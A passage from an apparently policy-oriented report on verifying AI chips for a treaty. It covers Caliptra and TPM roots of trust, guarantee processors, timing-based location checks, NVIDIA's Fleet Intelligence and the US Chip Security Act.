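Caliptra's design releases are much better documented than the products that use it. The roadmap in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, a slide presentation with the same title as the specification, dates version 1.0 to February 2024 and version 2.1 to September 2025. The hardware code for 2.1 arrived slightly later, and CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced it on 15 October.

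| Date | Event | What a chip designer obtained |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Version 0.5 and public launch | Draft specification and initial code |
| February 2024 | Version 1.0 | Identity, measurement and attestation |
| September 2024 | Version 1.1 | Corrections and faster signature checks |
| April 2025 | Version 2.0 | The subsystem and quantum-resistant signatures |
| October 2025 | Version 2.1 | Quantum-resistant key exchange and key management for encrypted drives |

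Work continues on version 2.2. CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists October 2026 talks on that version's USB interface for loading firmware and on wider testing of its individual circuits.

According to SemiAnalysis, Google and Microsoft aimed to put Caliptra in their own chips in 2024, with AMD following soon after. Google and Microsoft also seemed likely to require it from every supplier of processors, network chips and storage controllers for their data centres. A CHIPS Alliance document describes Caliptra as a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server chips. An intercept is the product generation in which a company plans to introduce a feature, so the term describes a plan and does not identify a chip that anyone can buy.

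The first identifiable products are chips that manage servers. ServeTheHome, a technology site, reports that ASPEED's AST2700 includes Caliptra. The AST2700 is a baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets operators monitor and restart a server remotely. Boot code for the chip in the QEMU emulator's repository handles Caliptra's firmware lists, which supports the report. Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its server-control chips. PUFsecurity (2026), which sells circuits for storing chip secrets, stated on 19 October 2026 that its technology was in ASPEED's Caliptra products and in security systems from several memory manufacturers and networking chip makers, which it did not name.

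Two other announcements are easy to misread as evidence of wider use. Axiado demonstrated its Caliptra chip working with servers built around AMD's Genoa and Turin processors, but the Caliptra block was in Axiado's chip, not in the processors. The Microsoft security chip that Kelly reports was "deployed in all new Azure servers in 2025" is the Azure Integrated HSM, a module that protects customers' keys. Microsoft lists it separately from Caliptra. Bryankel's post claims "broad adoption" of Caliptra but doesn't name a product.

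There seems to be no public confirmation, as of October 2026, that any leading AI accelerator contains Caliptra. The start-up process that Gu and colleagues traced on NVIDIA's H100 begins in NVIDIA's own Foundation Security Processor. AMD (2026) announced in May that it had started to increase production of its Venice server processors, the kind of product its commitment covered. But Venice is a CPU, not an accelerator, and the commitment and production date do not prove that it contains Caliptra. A company could also include Caliptra without advertising it, and NVIDIA and Google, as founders, may already have it in newer accelerators. A treaty negotiator should ask chip makers for a list of models and the Caliptra version in each. Until they supply one, it would be unsafe to assume that the chips already installed contain Caliptra.

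OpenTitan, another open root of trust, took longer to reach production, more than five years from its launch. Google and lowRISC, a British non-profit company, launched it in November 2019, and Google announced in February 2025 that the Taiwanese company Nuvoton had begun fabricating production chips. The design combines a small open-source processor called Ibex with circuits for cryptography, and the team had to finish a complete separate chip for the first version. Caliptra's designers took about 16 months from launch to version 1.0, but that was a release of code, which comes earlier than a working chip. Caliptra's adopters still have to fit the block into a much larger product and wait for that product's release.

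### What a rival gains from published code

Unlike NVIDIA's closed firmware, Caliptra is open, so a suspicious state's engineers can read the circuit description, run it in a simulator, and search for flaws without asking permission or revealing what they are looking for. The project publishes its test programs and results with each release, and according to Bryankel, independent firms carry out formal verification. If many makers use the same unmodified block, one good review covers a large part of many chips.

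Outsiders have already done such reviews. Microsoft commissioned NCC Group's *Caliptra Security Assessment* (2023), which appeared before version 1.0. In May 2026, Caspia Technologies (2026) reported that its automated analysis had found 10 critical items and more than 50 high-priority ones. One group of findings concerned how the circuit encodes its internal states, which could make it easier for an attacker to push the chip into a protected state with an electrical disturbance. Caspia sells the tool that produced these results and has an interest in finding problems, so the count needs independent confirmation. Still, the analysis shows that a company outside the founding group can examine the design in detail.

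Caspia counted over 700 design files and more than 300,000 lines of hardware code in Caliptra. This is far easier to review than a complete GPU, but too much for one careful engineer to read in a month. A state would need a specialist team, which would have to repeat part of the work for each new version.

Anyone may read Caliptra's code, contribute to it or use it in a chip under a permissive licence. But according to the CHIPS Alliance presentation, a technical committee of the four founding companies decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote and controls the use of the Caliptra trademark. All four companies are American. A rival could copy the design and manage its own version, but would lose the uniformity that makes a shared review worthwhile. It would still have to establish that a manufactured chip matches the published code.

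CHIPS Alliance's published code also leaves out some of the work needed to make a secure chip: fitting the block to a particular factory's process, adding physical countermeasures to the layout, designing analog circuits, testing after manufacture, and certification. Companies now sell some of these pieces. PUFsecurity supplies the device secrets, fuses and source of random numbers, and reports that an independent assessment in 2026 tested its product against electrical disturbances and leaks through power use or timing. EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust* describes a Rambus product that sits beside an unmodified Caliptra core and adds a secure processor, protected memory and drivers. These products make adoption easier, but they also put more supplier-specific circuitry in the part of the chip that a verifier has to assess.

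The larger obstacle for a treaty is that Caliptra does not monitor the chip's main work. The specification lists its services as loading firmware, deriving identities and signing for other parts of the chip, storing measurements, and checking firmware signatures. These are all control-plane services, which help start or configure a device but do not handle the data it processes. None of them counts arithmetic operations or estimates the chip's location, so a Caliptra report has the same gaps as NVIDIA's.

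Such functions could be attached to the signing service. A counter elsewhere on the accelerator could send its total to Caliptra, which would sign it with a key tied to the measured firmware. The verifier would then know which firmware had requested the signature, but not whether the total was right, because that depends on the counter and on every circuit and program between it and Caliptra. Putting the counter inside Caliptra would not solve this, since the counter would still need a trustworthy connection to the arithmetic units. It would also be the sort of addition that Kelly wanted to keep out.

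It is fair to call Caliptra a ready foundation for identity and boot measurement in future chips whose makers adopt it. For usage and location, it provides only a signature, and the measurements must come from elsewhere.

### A guarantee processor beside the accelerator

One response is to leave the accelerator's own security block unchanged and do the measuring in a separate device. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a guarantee processor, an open-source computer that would sit between an AI chip and everything outside it. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold one guarantee processor and one or more AI chips. The processor would check what enters and leaves the AI chip against an agreed rule and sign a short conclusion, for instance that a training run stayed below a certain number of operations. The owner would not have to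 show anyone the model or the exact count.

A second paper in the series, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), considers what such a processor would have to observe and lists five sources of information. The accelerator's memory holds the model's weights and the intermediate results of training. The instructions sent to the chip indicate what work it should do, although they prove little unless the chip reliably carries them out. Network traffic shows how accelerators divide a large job, which is hard to infer from one chip because each may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. Performance counters record totals such as the number of arithmetic operations. Power use is a cruder measure, but an owner would find it hard to fake without altering the hardware. If the processor combined several sources, an owner who wanted to cheat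 would have to falsify all of them consistently.

The processor only needs to observe the accelerator to support a statement about past work, but to support a promise about future work, it must also be able to stop an accelerator that is about to break the rule. Such promises also require a reliable clock, a source of random numbers, and an update process that accepts new rules only from authorized parties. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor could block the chip unless the owner installs a firmware update about every three months. They leave open who may change the rules, and the options range from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states.

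Petrie and Aarne prefer to get both observation and control through an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator. This could reduce the verifier's need to understand or trust the accelerator's internal design, which would be a major advantage if the accelerator came from a rival's supplier.

An interlock could also show which machines worked together, which NVIDIA's attestation does not. Under Petrie and Aarne's scheme, the operator first declares which devices will exchange data. Each guarantee processor obtains the public keys of its declared partners, either from a governance body that approves the connection or from a local list. It then generates a random session key for its outgoing data, encrypts that key separately for each approved partner and sends it. A device outside the declared group never receives the session key, so it cannot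 read the traffic. If the governance body handles the approvals, it also gets a record of the cluster's layout before the work begins.

All this takes much more computing power than Caliptra has. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encrypting an H100's traffic with the formula

share of the chip's computing power = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵),

where 75 is the approximate number of operations needed to encrypt and authenticate one byte, and 1.98 × 10¹⁵ is the number of 8-bit integer operations that the H100 can perform per second. For NVLink, at 900 gigabytes per second, this comes to about 3 per cent. For the chip's main memory, at 3,000 gigabytes per second, it is about 11 per cent. Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce the burden, but Caliptra's specification explicitly does not require encryption at the speed of a data link. They would also like the guarantee processor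 to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell GPU, which would take about half a per cent of that GPU's power. A microcontroller of 118,000 gates is nowhere near this.

A guarantee processor could still use Caliptra or OpenTitan to hold its keys and check its firmware. Petrie and Aarne think existing processor designs, including open-source ones, could meet at least a minimal version of their requirements. Caliptra and OpenTitan already have published code, protected keys and circuits for checking signatures. A designer would have to add a faster processor, high-speed encryption and a connection to the accelerator's data. The Rambus product divides the work similarly on a smaller scale, with an unmodified Caliptra core for identity and a separate secure processor for other tasks.

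Where a guarantee processor sits affects both the quality of its evidence and how hard it is to install. One built into the accelerator's die would have the best access and be the hardest to bypass, but it would need the manufacturer's help and could not be added to chips already in use. Petrie and Aarne also consider four places where existing hardware might serve or a new part might fit.

| Location | What the processor could observe | Main difficulty |
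|---|---|---|
| Existing controllers on the AI chip | The chip's internal state | Closed designs that outsiders cannot easily audit |
| A card in a spare PCIe slot | The accelerator's memory | Other components could falsify the readings, and NVIDIA's protected mode blocks this access |
| The network card | Traffic between servers, and possibly the accelerator's memory | It has to keep up with very fast links and fit each cloud company's network |
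| The server-management module | Power use, and possibly the accelerator's memory | It is off the main data path, so its readings are easier to fake |

They regard the network card as the most promising retrofit. It already sits on the path between servers, often has its own processors and encryption circuits, and can come from a different company than the accelerator. Amazon uses its Nitro network cards as a security boundary. But traffic that stays within a server or rack does not pass through the card, so a rule about work inside one large rack would require either access to the accelerators' memory or an enclosure around the whole rack.

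The server-management module is the easiest to replace, and Caliptra has appeared there first. ServeTheHome shows ASPEED's AST2700 mounted on a module of this type. Engineers could therefore start there by building an early guarantee processor from parts that contain Caliptra, which would give it a sound identity and signed firmware measurements. However, the processor could not block the accelerator's data from that position or verify that the readings it received were genuine.

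## What a trusted platform module in the server can add

The trusted platform module (TPM) is older than Caliptra and far more common. Intel's *Determine security ramifications to protect personal data and information* claims that most computer systems include a separate TPM chip and that Windows has supported TPMs for more than ten years. A TPM provides evidence about the host, meaning the server's main processor and the software it starts. In an AI server, however, the GPUs do most of the computation, and a TPM provides no direct evidence about them.

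### Registers, keys and quotes

A TPM stores and signs measurements that other components send it. On Intel servers with measured launch, the first measurements come from microcode inside the CPU, according to *Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2015), a NIST report written with Intel and two security companies. A verifier therefore has to trust the CPU's microcode as well as the TPM.

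The measurements go into platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software can only add a measurement to a PCR by the hash rule for measured boot, so it cannot write a value of its choice. Arthur and Challener call this update an "extend" in *Platform Configuration Registers*.

In a small example, the register starts at 0 and the firmware, bootloader and kernel have the measurements 12, 45 and 78. The example replaces the real hash function with a toy one that squares a number and keeps the remainder after division by 997. At each step, the module writes the new measurement after the old register value and applies the function to the combined number. The right-hand column repeats the process with an altered bootloader, whose measurement is 46.

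| Stage | Original start-up | Altered bootloader |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 012 → 144 | 012 → 144 |
| Bootloader | 14445 → 880 | 14446 → 858 |
| Kernel | 88078 → 315 | 85878 → 550 |

The kernel is the same in both columns, but the final value changes from 315 to 550 because the kernel's measurement is combined with a different earlier value. The final value also depends on order, so measuring the kernel before the original bootloader gives 962. Anyone could find inputs that defeat this toy function in seconds, so real TPMs use functions such as SHA-256.

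A verifier cannot tell from the final value which stage changed, so the host keeps a log of every measurement in ordinary memory. A dishonest host can edit the log, but a verifier who recalculates the final value from the edited entries will get a result that does not match the register.

The TPM's attestation report, called a quote, covers whichever registers the verifier selects. The maker gives each TPM a unique endorsement key, usually with a certificate. The TPM signs quotes with a separate attestation key that a certificate authority has linked to the endorsement key. Using separate keys protects privacy, because a user can have several attestation keys that outsiders cannot easily connect. A treaty verifier would want to recognise each server, so it would ask for the endorsement certificate. A TPM 2.0 quote also includes a count of the TPM's resets, so the verifier can tell whether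 the machine has restarted since the last report.

### Separate chips, firmware TPMs and virtual TPMs

Manufacturers and cloud companies provide the same TPM commands in different ways, and the choice affects whom the verifier has to trust.

A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the server's board, so the verifier has to trust its maker and the wiring between it and the CPU. An owner with access to that wiring could try to send the TPM the measurements of a clean start while the CPU runs something else. Researchers have also broken some TPM products. But a discrete TPM can come from a different supplier than the CPU, which could help two states that distrust each other's manufacturers. The TPM 2.0 standard also supports China's national algorithms for signatures, hashing and encryption.

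A firmware TPM is a program that runs in a protected mode of a general-purpose processor or security controller. It has no exposed connection that an attacker could tap. When it runs on the CPU, however, the CPU's maker supplies both the code that takes the first measurements and the TPM that signs them, and a flaw in the protected mode could compromise the TPM's keys.

A virtual TPM is software that gives each virtual machine its own set of registers and keys. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) stress in *Proof of Cloud* that a virtual TPM is only as trustworthy as the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines. If an operator copies a saved virtual machine that already contains an attestation key, the copy has the same identity as the original. Newer designs from Intel and the COCONUT project put the virtual TPM inside memory that the CPU protects from the host. This keeps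 the hypervisor from altering the registers but does not tie the virtual machine to a particular server.

A verifier would also want to know what code the TPM itself is running. Before the latest specification, users had no cryptographic way to check this and had to assume that the TPM worked correctly, according to *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* (2025) from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that publishes the standard. TPMs built to earlier versions will be in servers for years, so a treaty that relied on them would depend on the same assumption.

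### NIST's location labels

NIST's 2015 project used the TPM to keep cloud workloads within a chosen country. Some organisations face legal limits on where their data may go, but cloud software moves virtual machines to whichever server is free. Bartock and colleagues built the system twice, once with HyTrust's management software on VMware servers and once with Intel's attestation software on OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform.

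An administrator first composed a label from attributes such as "USA" and "MD" for Maryland. Provisioning software then stored a hash of the label in a part of the TPM's memory that survives a loss of power. Each time the hypervisor started, the server extended the label into a register, so the next quote covered both the software and the label. A separate server, the trust authority, compared the quote with the values recorded at set-up. The cloud software checked the result before moving a virtual machine and blocked the move if the destination lacked the right label. In one version, an auditing script read the registers every ten minutes.

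The project proved that a server with a recognised TPM had started approved software and still carried the label its operator had given it. It did not establish where the server was. If someone had driven the server from Maryland to Mexico, the label and the register value would have stayed the same, and the trust authority would have kept reporting a match. A measurement of position, such as one based on signal travel time, should change when the server moves.

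In NIST's scenario, the organisation that sets up the server also sets the label, and it presumably wants the label to be right. Under a treaty, that organisation is the prover, so its label would be no better evidence than its own statement. An inspector could instead write the label during a visit and sign a statement naming the building and the TPM's endorsement key. The label would then prove that the server was in the building that day. Seals on the rack or repeated visits would have to show that it had stayed there since.

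### Tying a virtual machine to a known data centre

Rezabek and colleagues address a newer version of the same problem. A TDX report shows that a confidential virtual machine runs on a genuine Intel CPU, but not whether that CPU is in a reputable data centre or an attacker's basement. Their design, Data Center Execution Assurance, adds evidence from a TPM. The cloud provider issues the certificate for the TPM's endorsement key, vouching that the TPM is in one of its buildings.

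Asking the machine for both reports does not prove that they describe the same machine. An attacker could run the virtual machine in the basement, rent an uncompromised server in the cloud, and forward every TPM request to that server. Both reports would still be genuine. The stronger form of the design, which uses a physical TPM on a server rented whole, includes four steps meant to prevent this attack.

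1. As the server starts, Intel's Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor, the virtual TPM program and a small attestation agent into registers 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.

2. The virtual TPM creates an attestation key that works only while those two registers hold the approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the public half of this key.

3. The confidential virtual machine puts the same hash into its own report, which Intel's attestation software signs.

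4. The verifier checks both certificate chains, the nonces and the shared hash. It also compares the TPM's registers with similar registers that the CPU keeps for the virtual machine.

A modified hypervisor would change the values in registers 17 and 18 and could no longer use the key. But matching values do not prove that the evidence came from one machine, because two servers with identical software produce the same values. Rezabek and colleagues tell machines apart by the TPM's certificate and a unique identifier in the CPU's report. An inspector could strengthen the link between CPU and TPM by recording which ones are in the same server.

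The researchers built a prototype on Google Cloud, the only one of five providers they surveyed that fully supported both forms of the design. In 500 trials, a quote took about 0.55 seconds on a physical TPM and 0.3 seconds on a virtual one. They estimate that the whole check would take about 0.6 seconds, which would be fast enough to run it frequently. They also prove mathematically that the design resists forwarding by an attacker who controls all the host's software.

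The proof depends on nobody tampering with the hardware. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party, because a provider caught attacking its own machines would lose more in reputation than it could gain. They also assume that sensitive keys are cleared when hardware leaves the protected site, since otherwise a TPM could keep its certificate after someone carried it away. These assumptions are sensible for a bank's customers but fail if the prover is a state that owns the data centre or can give orders to the company that does.

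The method may still be useful with a different certifier. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could vouch for privately owned hardware if it combined attestation with tamper-evident enclosures and records of intrusions. A treaty inspectorate could be that authority, certifying the TPMs it had seen installed and revoking the certificate of any server whose seal was broken. A virtual TPM's certificates often reveal the cloud region, but the prover could keep such details private by having the confidential virtual machine check the certificates internally. The machine would then release only a yes or no, or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the certificate belongs to an approved list without revealing its details.

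### Binding the accelerator to the host

The evidence so far describes only the host. Suppose an inspector approves a server with eight GPUs. A technician later shuts it down, moves the GPUs to a host in an undeclared building, and restarts the first server. The first server's TPM, firmware and hypervisor are unchanged, so its quote may still match the reference values. A server's firmware can record the start-up code stored on a plug-in card, but all cards of one model may carry the same code. The GPUs keep their own keys and work in any compatible server.

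GPU attestation could close part of this gap if a measured program on the host requested it. Existing functions would be enough for an exchange like the following, but someone would have to write the program and both sides would have to approve it.

1. The verifier sends a nonce to the attestation agent, whose code the TPM's registers already cover.

2. The agent hashes the nonce together with the TPM's public attestation key and sends the result to every GPU as the nonce for its report.

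3. Each GPU returns a signed report with the certificate that identifies it.

4. The agent extends a hash of all the GPU reports into an unused register and asks the TPM for a quote with the verifier's original nonce.

5. The verifier checks the quote and the GPU reports, then compares the GPU identities with the list recorded for that server.

A valid result would show that approved software on a known host had just obtained reports from the listed GPUs. The same software should set up the encrypted session with each GPU, so that the GPU that signs the report also receives the work. It would have to refuse any GPU it reached over a network. Even then, a state that owns the server could try to lengthen the connection with hardware that no register covers, in order to place the GPUs elsewhere.

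The exchange also doesn't stop anyone from removing a GPU. The verifier would notice a missing report at the next check, so with daily checks a GPU could work elsewhere for almost a day. The TPM's reset count would help, because a technician normally has to power a server down to take out its GPUs, and the verifier could ask about any unexplained restart. Offline licensing would give operators a stronger reason to leave GPUs in place. If the issuer renewed a GPU's allowance only after a valid joint report, a GPU in a hidden host would stop working once its current allowance ran out, provided its firmware was intact.

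The TPM would then be one of several roots of trust in the same server. Its main advantages are that it is already widely installed and that its standard is published. According to Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library*, that standard became the international standard ISO/IEC 11889 in 2015. The standard defines how a TPM should behave, but a maker can keep its own circuits and firmware secret.

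| | GPU firmware | Caliptra | TPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the machine | Inside the accelerator | A block inside a processor or other chip | A separate chip on the board, CPU firmware, or software under a hypervisor |
| What it measures or records | The GPU's firmware and configuration | Its own firmware, and hashes of the surrounding chip's firmware | The host's firmware, bootloader, and operating system or hypervisor |
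| Who certifies the key | NVIDIA, for its own GPUs | The chip maker; the owner can add a second identity | The TPM's maker, or the cloud provider for many virtual TPMs |
| Openness | Closed firmware, with open-source drivers | Published circuits, boot code and firmware; the surrounding chip may be closed | Published standard; many products are closed |
| Installed base | NVIDIA data-centre GPUs since Hopper | Some server-management chips; no public confirmation in a leading AI accelerator | Very common in PCs and servers |

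## From a signed identity to a proven location

A chip that can sign a fresh challenge already has much of what it needs to prove roughly where it is. A server at a known location sends the chip a nonce, the chip returns a signed reply, and the round-trip time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Unlike NIST's location labels, this measurement changes when the chip moves.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares timing with more familiar ways to locate a chip. In good conditions a GPS receiver finds its position to within about 3 metres, but satellite signals often fail to reach inside a data centre, and researchers have faked them for about $200. A chip could instead report its internet address or nearby phone masts and wifi networks, but an owner can falsify those cheaply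 too. Timing is far less accurate, with an error of roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres depending on the method. IAPS still prefers it because an owner has less control over the speed of a signal than over what a receiver picks up.

### Distance from a round trip

The server notes the time on its own clock when it sends the nonce and again when the reply arrives. It doesn't use the chip's clock, so the owner gains nothing by resetting that. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the chip is d kilometres away and the round trip takes t milliseconds, the signal has covered at least 2d kilometres, so

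2d ≤ 200t, and therefore d ≤ 100t.

A reply that arrives after 5 milliseconds comes from within 500 kilometres. The chip is usually much closer than that, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS traces a message from Moscow to New York that passed through Stockholm and Munich and travelled 11,050 kilometres to cover a distance of 7,500. Some routes are much slower. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai was about 356 milliseconds, for which the formula gives a limit of 35,600 kilometres. No two places on Earth are that far apart, so a reply that slow would not narrow down the chip's location. A useful server has to be near the chip and well connected to it.

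The chip also needs time to produce its signature. If p is the shortest time in which it could do so, the verifier can tighten the limit to

d ≤ 100(t − p).

Signing can take much longer than the signal's travel. If the verifier didn't subtract signing time, the 0.55-second TPM quote that Rezabek and colleagues measured would give a distance limit of 55,000 kilometres, which is longer than the equator. Even if the verifier subtracted the usual signing time, a variation of 10 milliseconds in that time would shift the result by 1,000 kilometres.

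A designer can avoid this problem by timing something quicker than a signature. The chip and the server first agree on a secret over an encrypted connection. The server then times a very short reply that only a holder of the secret can compute, and the chip signs a record of the exchange afterwards. Cryptographers call this distance bounding. It works only if the chip's firmware keeps the secret inside the chip. Otherwise, a helper near the server could use the secret to answer in the chip's place.

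Radio and satellite links can also carry signals faster than fibre, at close to the vacuum speed of light, which is about 300 kilometres per millisecond. At that speed, the limit becomes 150t. No signal can travel faster, but the larger radius makes it harder to clear an honest chip. Based on some experiments with real network delays, IAPS suspects that more than half of honest chips might fail a test that assumes the vacuum speed.

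### A worked example with two servers

Suppose an owner declares a data centre midway between Singapore and Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres apart, and the verifier has a server in each city. Both servers measure a round trip of 5 milliseconds. The verifier knows that the chip needs at least 3 milliseconds to sign, so the signal travelled for at most 2 milliseconds and the chip is within 200 kilometres of each city. Circles of that radius around the two cities overlap in a lens-shaped area about 100 kilometres wide and 265 kilometres long, with the declared site at its centre. At the speed of light in a vacuum, each radius would be 300 kilometres, and the area would be about 300 kilometres wide and 520 kilometres long.

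If the owner delays every reply by another 3 milliseconds, each radius grows to 500 kilometres. The chip could then be almost anywhere in the region, but the enlarged area still contains its true position. The owner cannot make the chip seem closer than it is, because the chip cannot sign a nonce before receiving it. A relay next to the server would not help, since it would have to forward the nonce to the chip and wait for the answer.

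An error in p is the main exception. If the chip in this example could really sign in 1 millisecond, the verifier would be deducting 2 milliseconds too many, and a chip 400 kilometres away could pass as one within 200 kilometres. The verifier should therefore deduct the fastest signing time an owner could achieve by any means, which is shorter than the time it normally observes.

Added delay does more damage when a verifier tries to estimate the chip's most likely position. IAPS cites an experiment in which Gill and colleagues used delays to move such an estimate by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. A fixed time limit avoids this problem because a reply within the limit counts as evidence, while a slower one is inconclusive. The limit depends on the distance to the nearest place the verifier wants to rule out. The distances below come from IAPS, and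 the times exclude signing time.

| Server and nearby chip | Place to rule out | Distance | Longest round trip, fibre speed | Longest round trip, vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gdańsk | Kaliningrad | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |
| Singapore | Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 3 ms | 2 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |

Advocates sometimes quote a single figure for how precisely timing can locate a chip. *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign document from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, claims about 50 miles (80 kilometres), which allows 0.8 milliseconds for the signal's round trip. A verifier could achieve this precision with a server in the same metropolitan area and a precisely known signing time, but not everywhere in the world.

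### The reply locates a key

A fast reply shows that something able to use the chip's key was within the distance limit. If the GPU is intact, that must be the GPU itself, because its certificate chain ties the key to one device. But if the owner has copied the key out of the hardware, a small computer near the server could send valid replies while the GPU worked in another country.

Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their proof of concept recognised individual GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests. A treaty would require the same accuracy across many thousands of chips, as they age and heat up, and when owners try to imitate a fingerprint. Until that is achieved, location checks based on timing will be only as secure as the key stored in each chip.

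A correct location also does not show who is using the chip. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites critics who observe that a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

The nearest thing to a deployed system is Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. In a December 2025 Reuters article carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, an NVIDIA official said that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers, about as accurately as other internet services can. Customers could choose whether to install it. Converge Digest (2026) reported the service's general release in May 2026.

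NVIDIA's own documents contain much less about location. Its launch post describes an agent, a small program on each server that sends data on GPU power, temperature, workload and faults to NVIDIA's cloud. Every day, or on request, the agent also collects signed attestation reports for NVIDIA's attestation service to check. Customers can view their GPUs by "compute zone", which can be a group of servers enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. The post does not mention a timed challenge, server positions or a margin of error. The documentation's overview page lists inventory, integrity and health monitoring, and it doesn't describe a location method either.

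The evidence for a timing check is therefore the official's statement to Reuters. NVIDIA's documents establish that the service has signed identities and a record of where the customer enrolled each server, but not how a timing check works. Alone, these identities and records would amount to a modern version of NIST's labels. A timing check could limit how far away the GPU is only if the GPU signs or otherwise authenticates the same message that the server times. If the agent only measures an ordinary network delay and sends it alongside a GPU report, the owner controls the software that supplies the measurement. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code, so an outside expert could at least examine the customer's end of the exchange.

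On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA made the optional tool mandatory for some customers. It will require AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States, often called neoclouds, to use Fleet Intelligence so that the US Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, NVIDIA said the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that the company would also check customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that NVIDIA has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what penalties it will impose.

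The 100,000 figure is only slightly more than the 80,000 Rubin GPUs that Google plans to allow at a single site. NVIDIA did not say how many of the 100,000 are Hopper models, which Fleet Intelligence can monitor but not attest. *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a September 2025 Transformer article, mentions a successful demonstration of timed location checks on H100s, so the lack of attestation seems to be a limit of the service and not of the hardware. Until NVIDIA adds attestation for Hopper, the number of monitored GPUs can't be taken as the number with a proven location.

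### What it would cost

Verifying location by timing is cheap because the chips already contain the keys. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Later estimates keep that figure for the firmware update but add the cost of servers. CSIS estimates that 100 to 500 servers would cost a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, consistent with the figure of about $25,000 per server that Transformer attributes to IAPS. The H100 demonstration used Google's existing cloud servers, so a real network might cost less. Even the highest estimate is small compared with the price of the chips.

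In a September 2026 study from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compared ways to verify where AI chips are. They concluded that the best two were physical inspections and timing checks, which they call ping-based location verification. Their cost-benefit analysis favoured timing checks, and they expect the most effective system to combine these with a few inspections. They studied export controls, so their result does not settle how many inspections a treaty would need.

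### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require some form of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a matching House bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the legislation in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). By November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

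Most recently, on 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed from lawmakers to attach the Act to the final defence package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* attributes this to people familiar with the negotiations. Congress still had to pass the package, but the Act was likely to become law because Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

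The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains. An owner could comply without any timing check, because a July 2025 text, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would accept timed replies to a trusted server, periodic on-site audits, certifications by a US-headquartered company that controls the chips, or other methods that the Commerce Secretary approves. A company's certificate may satisfy an export regulator, but a rival state would have little reason to believe it.

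Chip companies have opposed the bill on technical grounds. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, objected in March 2026 that the bill's requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. In a July 2025 letter, the association and other trade groups had asked for a full review of feasibility and standards before any legislation. CSIS reports further objections, including that a state that controls its own networks could interfere with the measurements, and that the bill's six-month deadline is far shorter than the two to three years a major chip redesign usually takes. The deadline objection is weaker if a software update is enough.

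Foster says that NVIDIA was more confident in private. According to Infobae, an Argentine news site, he told *MIT Technology Review* that NVIDIA's representatives said in technical conversations that of course they could do it, but never put anything in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment and has not confirmed his account. Foster co-sponsors the bill, so he has an interest in making it seem practical. Still, NVIDIA's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers fits his account and weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible. The decision does little to answer the complaint that tracking is untested, because NVIDIA has published no results from an attempt to deceive the system.

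The Act covers only the location of chips. The Action Fund quotes a clause saying that the Act may not be read as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip's functions. Foster plans a bill next year that would go further by requiring advanced processors to verify an operating licence before they connect. This resembles the licensing schemes researchers have proposed for GPU firmware.

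### From export enforcement to a treaty

An export regulator can accept a location check that some smugglers evade. It wants to know whether chips sold to, say, Malaysia have gone to China, and it benefits from each smuggler it catches. IAPS compares an imperfect location check to a spam filter, which is useful even though skilled senders get past it. The regulator can also rely on NVIDIA to identify the chips and run the servers, because NVIDIA is in the same country and depends on the regulator for export licences.

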